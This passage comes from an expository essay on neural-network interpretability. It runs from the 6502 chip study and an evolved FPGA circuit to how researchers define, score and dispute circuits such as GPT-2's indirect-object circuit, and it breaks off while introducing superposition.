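The 186 transistors in the last row look the most interesting, since disabling some of them stops only Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording raise the idea that these might be Donkey Kong transistors but reject it as absurd, because Donkey Kong is a program that the chip reads from memory, and the chip runs every program with the same registers and adders.

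A general-purpose part can look specific to one game. Suppose a stuck transistor makes one column of an adder produce the wrong carry, but only when the column's three inputs are all 1. If Donkey Kong needs that addition before its first frame and the other two games don't, only Donkey Kong will fail. The transistor does the same job in all three games, and a fourth game might well need it too. Removing n₃ from the three-neuron adder could mislead for the same reason.

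The larger groups are no easier to interpret. A transistor whose removal stops every game might belong to the clock, or to an instruction that all programs use. One whose removal has no effect might serve instructions that none of the games reached, or it might have been on most of the time anyway. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more if they had controlled the program, for instance by having the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation. Their complaint is therefore partly about the tests they could run, and researchers can choose much better tests for a neural network.

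### Results that looked like a brain's

The analysis of the wiring came closest to what a chip engineer does. An algorithm grouped the transistors around three of the registers by their connections and the distances between them. One group contained clocked transistors, which store the chip's state. Two others were mostly inverters, and another connected the registers to a data bus. These differences are real, but the algorithm was designed to find types of cell, and the 6502 has only one physical type of switching transistor. The groups did not show how the transistors work together to store a byte or add two numbers. An engineer with the same netlist would have asked what logical function each small cluster computes.

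Neuroscientists also plot tuning curves, which show how a neuron's activity varies with a property of a stimulus. For Space Invaders, Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and plotted this against the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, some with a single peak. Yet none of the five transistors they displayed was directly related to the pixel's brightness. The curves probably reflected different stages of the game, because the picture and the processor's work both change between stages. The study of curve detectors also used tuning curves, but its artificial images and analysis of the weights could have revealed a similar mistake.

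The correlations between transistors were also misleading. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs showed almost no correlation, which suggests that they switch independently. But a model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how often many of them switched together. Recordings from real neurons show the same pattern, and neuroscientists often study it to learn how neurons interact. Since simple switches also produce it, the pattern reveals little about what the parts compute.

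Jonas and Kording then averaged the activity of neighbouring transistors, much as a brain scan averages over neurons. Different regions of the chip had their own rhythms, and the spread of frequencies resembled that of brain signals, but the rhythms were by-products of the processor's work and played no part in it. They also ran a Granger causality test on these averages, which checks whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another region's future activity beyond what that second region's own past allows. The results correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the processor keeps the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall, however, they missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and in Donkey Kong they wrongly showed communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Nobody could have told which results were correct without the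 processor's block diagram.

The last analysis was the most successful. It used dimensionality reduction to describe the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a combination of six patterns that rise and fall over time. The researchers chose six because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and found that two patterns followed the two phases of the clock and another followed the signal for reading or writing memory. These signals matter to the chip, but almost everything in a processor depends on its clock, so finding the clock signals explains very little about how the processor decodes an instruction. The researchers could name the patterns only because they had the list of known signals.

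### Which methods interpretability uses

According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, neuroscientists disagreed sharply when Jonas presented the work at a workshop. Some said they had had the same idea years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski objected that in a brain "the software is the hardware", and that brains also differ from chips in their origins and redundancy.

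That last difference also separates neural networks from the 6502. The games were never part of the chip, so no transistor could be specialised for one of them. A network's weights hold both its general machinery and the particular things it has learned, so a component could matter for only one task. Researchers can therefore learn more from ablating part of a network than Jonas and Kording could from ablating transistors in the 6502. An ablation still shows only that the component was needed on the inputs tested, and the rest of the network may partly compensate for its removal.

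A more basic reply is that the experiment tested the methods of neuroscience, not those of chip engineering. An engineer would have started by looking for gates in the netlist. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They write that they could have searched for adders if they had known that the processor contained any, and they blame neuroscience's current approaches rather than neuroscientists.

Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes another way to study a chip: vary the voltages on a single transistor until its behaviour is clear, then do the same with larger and larger groups, using the wiring diagram to fit them together. Benster thinks this would be hard to apply to a brain, because nobody knows what its modules are or whether it has this kind of hierarchy.

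Interpretability research uses methods from both neuroscience and engineering. Among the neuroscience methods, ablation corresponds to removing transistors, and describing a neuron by the images that activate it corresponds to plotting a tuning curve. A sparse autoencoder, like the search for six patterns, breaks recorded activity into components that people then try to name, though it uses far more of them. Among the engineering methods, Elhage and colleagues traced the connections between attention heads as an engineer would trace wires, and Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt the curve detectors from their own account of the algorithm.

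The engineer's methods have worked best on small models and in the early layers of vision models. In large language models, Olsson and colleagues had to rely on behavioural tests instead. The 6502 experiment therefore raises the most doubt about work on large language models, which are the models people most want to understand.

### A circuit that nobody designed

Jonas, in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, explains that we understand the 6502 so well because people designed everything about it, from the transistors to the software. If chips are readable because people design them, a chip that nobody designed should be hard to read. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes such a circuit.

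Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that engineers can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. Each cell in its grid can act as a logic gate and pass signals to its four neighbours. The task was to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using a corner of the chip with 10 × 10 cells and 1,800 bits of settings. A clock to time the tones would have made this easy, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell reacts within about five billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second to complete a cycle.

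A program began with 50 random settings, none of which could distinguish the two tones. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played both tones and measured how much the average output voltage differed between them. Settings that produced larger differences were more likely to be used for the next generation, which the program made by recombining them and changing a few bits at random. After about 4,100 generations, the output was a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 for the other. The run took two to three weeks.

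The chip's cells could work as digital logic gates, the abstraction that makes an ordinary processor readable, but the evolutionary procedure did not require them to. Digital designers let feedback loops act only at fixed moments, so that every gate has time to settle at a clean 0 or 1. In the evolved circuit, the loops ran freely, and the gates could act as the amplifiers they physically are.

Thompson held cells at constant values to find which ones the circuit needed. It needed only 32 of the 100, and some of these had no connection that could affect the output. One cell's output was connected to nothing, yet the circuit worked very badly when Thompson held that cell constant. He suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, which a netlist would not show. A netlist would also omit the effects of temperature and position. Warming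 or cooling the chip shifted the frequencies that the circuit could separate, and the best circuit's score fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip.

Later analysis partly explained how the circuit works. The circuit measures how long each input pulse stays high, which is 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one. The output is correct within 200 nanoseconds after the pulse ends. But no one could detect the circuit doing anything during the pulse. Its feedback loops settle almost at once, its power consumption drops to the resting level, and a detector built to catch extremely short signals found none.

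The length of the pulse must leave some trace in the silicon, perhaps a slow change of charge in a place where nobody intended to store any. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the effect. The analysts worked out how the rest of the circuit turns this trace into a steady output, and found that the unconnected cells lie beside signal paths whose timing is critical. Although they did not know how the circuit keeps time, they could conclude that it is very unlikely to start malfunctioning after working normally for a long time, because every pulse resets it.

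Much of what made this circuit so strange cannot happen in a neural network. Apart from small rounding differences between machines, the weights and the code determine everything the network does, so there is no equivalent of an unconnected cell that matters. But Thompson's procedure and the training of a network both reward behaviour, regardless of whether anyone can follow the mechanism. Thompson explains that human designers have to break a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact, or they couldn't design it at all. Evolution and training don't need to do this. The tone detector wasn't the only evolved circuit that was hard to understand. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Bird and Layzell, who evolved oscillators, often couldn't work out even the designs that kept to the rules.

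### A network that somebody designed

The trading firm Jane Street has published almost the opposite case, a neural network that people designed by hand. Its *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* explains the puzzle and how a university student called Alex solved it. Solvers received all the weights and had to work out what the network does. They also received one example, the input "vegetable dog", which gives the output 0. Almost every other input also gives 0.

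Alex saw immediately that nobody had trained this network, because all its weights were whole numbers. The last two layers were also easy to read. They compare 16 numbers, each one byte long, with 16 stored targets. For a byte v and a target x, the network computes

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

If v equals x, the three terms are 0, 0 and 1, and the result is 1. If v is larger than x by a whole number k, the result is (k − 1) − 2k + (k + 1), which is 0. If v is smaller, every term is 0. The last layer adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so its total is positive only if all 16 bytes match. This is the same kind of arithmetic as in the three-neuron adder, except that the designers could rely on exact integers.

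The layers before these were far harder. Alex spent hours tracing connections without finding a part that made sense. He then treated the network as a set of equations and used a solver to look for an input that would produce the right bytes. He cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 by merging neurons that only passed a value along, but the solver still didn't finish. He then worked out each neuron's possible range and switched to a different type of solver, which reduced the problem to 20,000 variables but got no further.

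Alex reasoned that the puzzle's makers would have wanted a function that a solver couldn't simply run backwards. Hash functions were the obvious candidates, because they turn a text into a number in a way that is meant to be hard to reverse. The sequence of layer widths repeated 32 times, which fitted this idea. He ran several common hash functions on the network's inputs, and MD5's output matched the values in the second-to-last layer.

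The network's answers differed from MD5's for inputs longer than 32 characters. Alex matched the network's neurons to the variables of an ordinary MD5 program and traced the error to the first seven layers. These layers store the input's length in bits as a series of bytes. A length of 384 should become 128, 1, 0, 0, but the network stored 384, 0, 0, 0. Jane Street's designers hadn't known about this mistake. Alex found it by reading the network, but only after he knew which algorithm to compare it with.

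Understanding the network still didn't reveal the answer, because MD5 is hard to reverse however it is computed. Alex found the secret input by trying pairs of English words. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) describes a quicker solution that didn't use the first 2,719 layers. The solver read the target hash from the last two layers, guessed that it was MD5 and tried phrases until "bitter lesson" worked.

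### Whether design makes the difference

In these two cases, researchers struggled to analyze the silicon circuit but succeeded with the neural network, the opposite of what people usually expect. An ordinary trained network shares some properties with each.

| | Evolved tone detector | Puzzle network | Ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Search that rewarded behaviour | Human design | Training that rewards behaviour |
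| Signals | Continuous voltages | Whole numbers | Continuous values |
| Do the listed parts and connections determine the behaviour? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Planned modules | None | The repeated blocks of MD5 | None below the level of the architecture |

The comparison is good evidence that what a system is made of doesn't determine how readable it is. A chip made for digital logic can be nearly unreadable, and a stack of ReLU layers can implement a textbook algorithm. The comparison is weaker evidence that design makes a system readable, because the two cases also differ in other ways. The puzzle network used exact whole numbers, which made it easier to simplify, and the tone detector depended on physical effects that its wiring diagram omits.

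The network's design helped Alex because it used an algorithm that he could recognise and look up. Hours of tracing the network's structure had got him nowhere, even though people had planned every layer. If Jane Street had invented a new hash function, he would have had no reference program and might have failed. The chip engineer's library of standard cells and the 6502's published instruction set help in the same way. Jane Street also wanted people to succeed. Its later puzzle, *Can you reverse engineer an ASIC?*, gives solvers the unlabelled layout of a chip, which the designers deliberately arranged to hint at what the chip does.

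A circuit does not strictly have to be designed to be readable, either. The curve detectors and induction heads came from training, and researchers have read both. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* adds two small networks that the researcher Stephen Casper had trained on labels that followed a hidden rule. The solvers worked out both the rule and how the network computed it in each case. But a person had chosen the rule, so they knew that there was something simple to find. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) warns that methods developed on neat examples may find only the simple mechanisms researchers already expect, when networks could be using many others.

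The two cases therefore support the narrower claim that a system is easier to read when it keeps its signals clean, divides its work into parts and uses methods the reader already knows. Human designers usually provide all three. Training might provide some of them, and only examining trained networks can show how often it does.

### Knowing every part

Some doubts about reading networks go beyond any particular method. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call neural networks "an exemplar of the pitfalls of reductionism", the attempt to understand a system through its smallest parts. We know every weight and operation exactly, yet we don't understand the network as a whole. They compare our position to that of a physicist who could see and move every atom in the universe.

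They describe what is missing using three levels of explanation proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr: what problem a system solves, what algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that algorithm. For a neural network, we know practically everything about the parts and very little about the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that low-level explanations may be difficult or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones, although they think this obstacle can be overcome.

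The 6502 supports only a mild version of the objection. Its netlist was complete enough to run Donkey Kong, yet Jonas and Kording's analyses didn't explain the chip, so complete knowledge of the parts is not enough by itself. But engineers do understand the 6502, because they have the right intermediate concepts, such as gates, to get from its transistors to its adders.

A more radical objection is that some networks may have no simpler description to find. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* mentions the view that networks are too distributed and unconstrained to have one. If so, the list of weights is already the shortest explanation of what the network does, and better methods wouldn't help.

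Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer with the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, their conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. Part of their argument is that a network that does well on new examples must have picked up regularities in its training data, and anything regular can be described more briefly than by listing every case. This is a good argument that networks contain structure, but it doesn't show that people can understand that structure. They themselves point out that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original. They think mechanistic interpretability needs the principle in order to succeed, which makes the principle worth testing but isn't evidence that it's true.

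*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues from the history of biology that researchers can fully reverse engineer neural networks, but that it will take about as much effort as biology has. Neither natural selection nor training favors structures that people can understand. Living things must have looked irreducibly complex to the first molecular biologists and geneticists, yet biologists worked out a great many of their mechanisms. Matching that effort would be hard, because biologists have had generations to study organisms that barely changed, while the largest AI models, as the paper notes, are growing far faster than the small ones that researchers have managed to interpret.

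## What counts as a circuit in a trained model

An engineer tracing a chip can often see where an adder ends, because most pairs of components have no wire between them. A transformer has few such gaps. In GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, every head and MLP block can read what the earlier ones wrote to the residual stream. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of this model with about 32,500 connections. Researchers have to choose where a circuit in such a network ends, and they disagree about how.

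### Where to draw the boundary

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights between them. For example, curve detectors and the line detectors that feed them form a circuit, which stays the same whatever the photograph shows. A whole attention head does not count as a part of a circuit under this definition, because one head may handle many unrelated features. The definition's usefulness depends on how well the features have been identified.

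Most work on language models starts from a task instead. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the model as a graph whose nodes are parts such as attention heads and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is the part of the graph responsible for some behaviour, such as completing one kind of sentence. The circuit includes any head the behaviour depends on, even if nobody can interpret it, and leaves out features the task doesn't need, however clear they are. Barez and colleagues also allow features as nodes, and they separate circuits for a capability, which researchers define by a set of example prompts, from circuits for the model's answer to one prompt.

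Researchers who use the task definition also have to decide what the rest of the model does during a test. Many have it supply typical values or values from another input. Chen and colleagues call a subgraph a "sheaf" if it can do the task even when every connection outside it carries zero. This standard is harder to meet. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) reports that circuits from earlier automated searches did poorly when they had to perform the task alone.

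Causal abstraction requires an algorithm as well as a location. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as the theoretical foundation of mechanistic interpretability. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm, specifies which of the network's activations stand for each variable, and checks that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network. The usual change is an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input but takes the activations for one variable from a different input.

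For the three-neuron adder, for example, one candidate algorithm counts the inputs that are 1, sets the carry to 1 if the count is at least 2, and computes the sum as the count minus twice the carry. In the network, n₁ holds the count and n₂ − n₃ holds the carry. For 1 + 1 + 0, the count is 2, the carry is 1 and the sum is 0. If we replace the carry in both with its value for 1 + 0 + 0, which is 0, the algorithm gives a sum of 2 − 0 = 2, and the network's output, n₁ − 2(n₂ − n₃), is also 2. Causal abstraction requires the two to match after such a replacement, even when the result isn't a valid binary digit.

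The nine NAND gates of the chip's adder implement a different algorithm. They first compute whether A and B differ, and only then use the carry from the previous column. The three neurons can't be doing this, because their activations are identical for 1 + 0 + 0 and 0 + 0 + 1, although A and B differ only in the first case. Causal abstraction can distinguish the two adders, but a test of outputs can't, because their truth tables are the same.

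The result depends on how freely researchers may map activations to variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if any mapping is allowed, every model fits every algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, which is not true of the adder's three neurons. Where the assumptions hold, a complicated enough mapping can perform the algorithm's computation, so a perfect match reveals nothing about the network. Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple mappings, such as those that match each variable to a direction in the activations, but this assumes that the network stores information that way.

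### Scoring a circuit

For circuits defined by a task, researchers measure how well the boundary fits. Let m be the average score for the behaviour, such as how far the model prefers the right word to the wrong one. M is the whole model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, C̄ is everything else with the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Arora and colleagues use two scores:

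faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing here, because a low score is good. It means that little of the behaviour survives without the circuit. (Barez and colleagues use the same word for a score that should be high.)

In an example with invented numbers, the whole model scores 4.0 and the fully ablated model scores 0.5, which leaves 3.5 points to explain.

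| Candidate circuit (invented numbers) | m(C) | m(C̄) | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few heads | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| One of two identical pathways | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| The whole model | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The few heads account for most of the behaviour, though a fifth of it remains without them. The middle row adapts a case from Wang and colleagues, in which a model has two identical pathways. Either one reproduces the behaviour perfectly on its own, and the model loses nothing when only one is removed, so an explanation that names only one leaves out half the mechanism. Researchers also want circuits to be small, because the whole model would get perfect scores as a circuit without explaining anything.

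Circuits in trained models rarely score well on every measure. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a faithfulness of 0.95 but a completeness of 0.2 for a circuit of 11 neurons on one prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers do the ablation, so a score means little unless we know the method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation can change the scores a great deal. For example, if a circuit contains one connection out of a head, a researcher can keep only that connection during the test or keep every connection that leaves the head. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*,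 found that keeping them all raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. In their main example, Mary and John go to the store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. On sentences of this kind, the right name had a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

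They worked backwards from the output, using a technique called path patching. For each head, they kept the original sentence but replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution for a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the right name's lead shrank, the head had been supplying useful information. They then looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on towards the input.

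The heads they found carry out a short algorithm: list the names, drop any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and produce a signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues had found to continue repeated sequences, contribute to the same signal. S-inhibition heads move this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to John. The name-mover heads attend to Mary instead and copy her name to the output.

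The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. If we count each head separately at each position in the sentence, it contains 1.1% of the total. When Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads with their average activations on sentences with three different names, the right name's lead fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of it. (They compared the two scores directly, without subtracting the score of a fully ablated model.)

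They also used a stricter test of completeness than the formula above. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should leave both with similar scores. The scores stayed close when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when a search program chose heads to make the scores differ as much as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead. Some of the mechanism was evidently missing, or the circuit's parts interacted in ways the account didn't capture.

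The circuit's boundary also excludes the MLP blocks, although the model can't do the task without the ones after the first layer. Wang and colleagues never ablated any MLP blocks while testing the circuit, so the 26 heads are sufficient only with those blocks still running. Excluding them from the circuit is reasonable in a study of attention, but the 87% doesn't measure how much of the whole mechanism the study explained.

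A different experiment supports the account better than the faithfulness score does. If the model relies on repetition to rule out John, adding a sentence that repeats Mary should cause more errors. With such a sentence added, the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without finding the circuit. Even so, the algorithm led to a prediction about new sentences that could easily have been wrong.

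### What an ablation can show

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that ablating all the name movers at once cut the right name's lead by only 5%. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying. They suspected dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so could teach it to cope with missing parts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that later layers compensate for an ablated attention layer even in models trained without dropout, which casts doubt on that explanation.

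Ablation understates a part's importance when the rest of the model compensates for its loss, so a small effect doesn't show that the part does little in the intact model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head adds 2 points to the right name's lead, and a later head adds an extra 1.5 points when the first is removed. Ablating the first head then lowers the lead by only 0.5 points, a quarter of what the head contributes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model made up for part of the loss.

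A large effect can also mislead. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked 12 neurons in a small language model choosing between two capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The effect carried over to new questions, and each neuron contributed a steady share of it. By the usual standards, these neurons look like part of a circuit for recalling capitals.

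Yavuz then set the neurons to the values they had on other capital questions, and the lead hardly changed. The neurons' activations were nearly the same whatever the question, so they weren't carrying the answer. The model just depended on a roughly constant signal from them. Similarly, cutting a chip's power supply would stop its adder from working, even though the power supply doesn't do the addition.

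In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. They describe a similar problem in neuroscience, where a zebra finch's song breaks down at once if researchers briefly silence a certain brain region but recovers if they destroy the region permanently. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits, so its effect doesn't show what the region itself does. To identify a part's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation it performs and predicting where an intervention should have an effect, what should change and what should stay the same. Wang and colleagues did some of this when they checked that the name movers raise the score of whichever name they attend to.

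### Many circuits for one task

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. A method's explanations are *identifiable* if only one explanation can meet the method's standards. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough to check every possible circuit. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

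Researchers found 85 subgraphs that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then tried to read the neurons in each subgraph as logic gates and found about 536 consistent readings per subgraph on average. One neuron can have several readings. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If we count any activation of at least 1 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate. If we count only 2 as "on", it is an AND gate. A chip's designers specify in advance which voltages count as 0 and which as 1, but nobody specifies which activations count as "on" for a neuron.

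Starting from an algorithm didn't narrow the explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched a network for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

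These networks were tiny and each learned a trivial task, and the evidence on whether the problem disappears in real models is mixed. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, so a language model might have fewer because it learns vastly more tasks. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits.

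Chen and colleagues have since found different circuits for the same task in GPT-2 itself. They searched for a sheaf that could complete the indirect-object sentences, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing connections from the first.

| | Connections | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sheaf | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| Second sheaf | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

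The sheaves share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either. When either sheaf is removed, the rest of the model does no better than guessing between the two names, so each sheaf looks complete as well as faithful. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) had suggested that a circuit with both properties would be relatively unique. Chen and colleagues argue that the sheaves differ from the backup heads because the parts of both sheaves are already active in the intact model, whereas the backup heads take over only after an ablation.

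Part of their explanation is that many connections each add a little to the right name's score, so different selections of them can add up to nearly the same total. If a model had 20 equally useful connections and any five were enough to put the right name ahead, it would contain 15,504 different five-connection circuits, but the mechanism would be all 20 connections together.

If this explanation is right, a stricter test should leave fewer rival circuits, and one of Chen and colleagues' own results suggests that it does. Using a search method called Edge Pruning, they found indirect-object circuits that overlapped by as little as 6% when the circuits only had to pick the right name out of two. When the circuits had to match the model's predictions for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34%. Some of the rivals probably pass the easier test without reproducing much else that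 the model does.

Their smallest sheaf shows how much a sufficient circuit can differ from the model's normal mechanism. Its three connections run from the input through the first MLP block and a single attention head to the output, and it picks the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had classed that head, 10.7, as a negative name mover because it lowers the score of the names it attends to. The sheaf sends nothing to the head's queries or keys, so the head presumably attends to every position about equally. It would then lower the score of John, who appears twice, more than that of Mary, who appears once. If so, the sheaf solves the task in a way that the intact model doesn't rely on.

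Other evidence suggests that many rival circuits are versions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on copying sequences of rare or common tokens. They extracted 75 circuits, and those for rare tokens looked quite different from those for common ones. But the connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The differences seemed to come from the search program, which must select among interchangeable connections and can select different ones each time.

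To check that their tests could detect a real difference, researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the network, and the tests correctly found different circuits.

Not all rival circuits are interchangeable, however. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and got circuits that did not function alike. Sometimes the problem is how the task is defined. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of the same task and found that a circuit from one variant was faithful to the others in fewer than half of the pairs. What we call one task, such as completing indirect-object sentences, may involve several different computations in the model. If so, a researcher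 who draws up a single list of example sentences mixes those computations together before the search for a circuit begins.

The lack of a unique explanation matters more for some uses than for others. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic view on which several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict and control the model. This view works for correcting one kind of mistake, but it is less satisfactory for predicting what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs, because circuits that give the same outputs on the test sentences can give different outputs elsewhere.

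Yavuz found that in language models the number of alternatives may depend on how sure the model is of its answer. He used questions that take two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France (the halfway answer) and then to Paris. Changing 12 neurons made a model prefer the halfway answer in 28 cases across three models. In 17 of these, two separate groups among the 12 neurons could each produce the change alone. This was true of 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. He chose the dividing line between less and more confident cases after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming.

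### The same algorithm in different heads

If the exact list of parts is partly arbitrary, it may be better to look for the algorithm. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits in the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies of each model throughout its training on 300 billion tokens. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over the role, and the model kept completing the sentences correctly.

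Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the steps of the algorithm had stayed the same. For each step, they compared the effect of ablating the expected heads with the effect of ablating every head that could influence that step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for over 70% at the final step. These shares stayed steady as individual heads joined and left the circuit, and were similar in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

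The researchers identified heads by testing for roles they already knew, which favours finding the same algorithm again. But they also compared these heads with all the others, which could have shown that the known roles no longer mattered much, and the comparison did not show this. The algorithm also varied somewhat between models. For example, the 160-million-parameter model lacked the duplicate-token heads found in the larger ones. Tigges and colleagues warn that the algorithms for harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, may be less consistent.

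In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) respond to the problem of identifiability by testing whether two models share an algorithm, which is easier than describing the algorithm. They alter parts of each model outside its known circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged, and measure how similar the internal activations of the resulting versions are. If the two models use the same algorithm, versions of one should resemble versions of the other about as closely as they resemble each other.

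They first tried this on 600 transformers built to carry out six known algorithms, and it distinguished the algorithms. On the indirect-object task, average agreement was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families do the task differently. For instance, heads that lower the score of repeated names improve performance on the task in Pythia models but worsen it in GPT-2. The families also differ in other ways, such as their training data, which could explain some of the gap.

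### Found or imposed

If a circuit is really in the network, different search methods, ablations and sets of equivalent examples should lead to circuits that at least behave alike. At present, the resulting circuits often behave differently. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping in equivalent examples can change a circuit substantially, and proposes stability guarantees as a remedy.

A method can return the same useless answer every time, so stability isn't enough to show that it has found a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across inputs, but largely because they contained the same MLP blocks whatever the task. Circuits made of neurons were specific to the task but varied from one input to the next.

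The best way to decide between two candidate circuits is to find an intervention for which they predict different results and try it on the intact model. The three-connection sheaf and the circuit described by Wang and colleagues give different predictions for head 10.7. In the sheaf, this head puts the right name ahead, so removing it should shrink the right name's lead. When Wang and colleagues replaced the head's direct contribution in the full model, the lead grew. The head therefore works against the right name in the intact model, as Wang and colleagues described, and the sheaf's method results from cutting away the rest of the network.

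Some rival circuits will predict the same result for every intervention anyone can think of. Two such circuits may be different descriptions of the same mechanism, much as an engineer can correctly describe an adder as transistors or as gates. If so, the choice between them depends on which one uses parts that people can understand.

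## The view that features must be separated first

Polysemantic neurons, which each respond to several unrelated things, make circuits hard to read because a weight between two of them has no single meaning. One influential view is that a network computes with features rather than neurons, and that each feature is a direction involving many neurons. On this view, researchers can't read a circuit until they find a better basis, meaning a different set of directions in which to describe the same activations.

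### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers can directly observe that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things. Superposition is one possible explanation, but not the only one. A layer is in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, and some neurons have to respond to more than one feature.

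The simplest is mixing. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, P and Q, with

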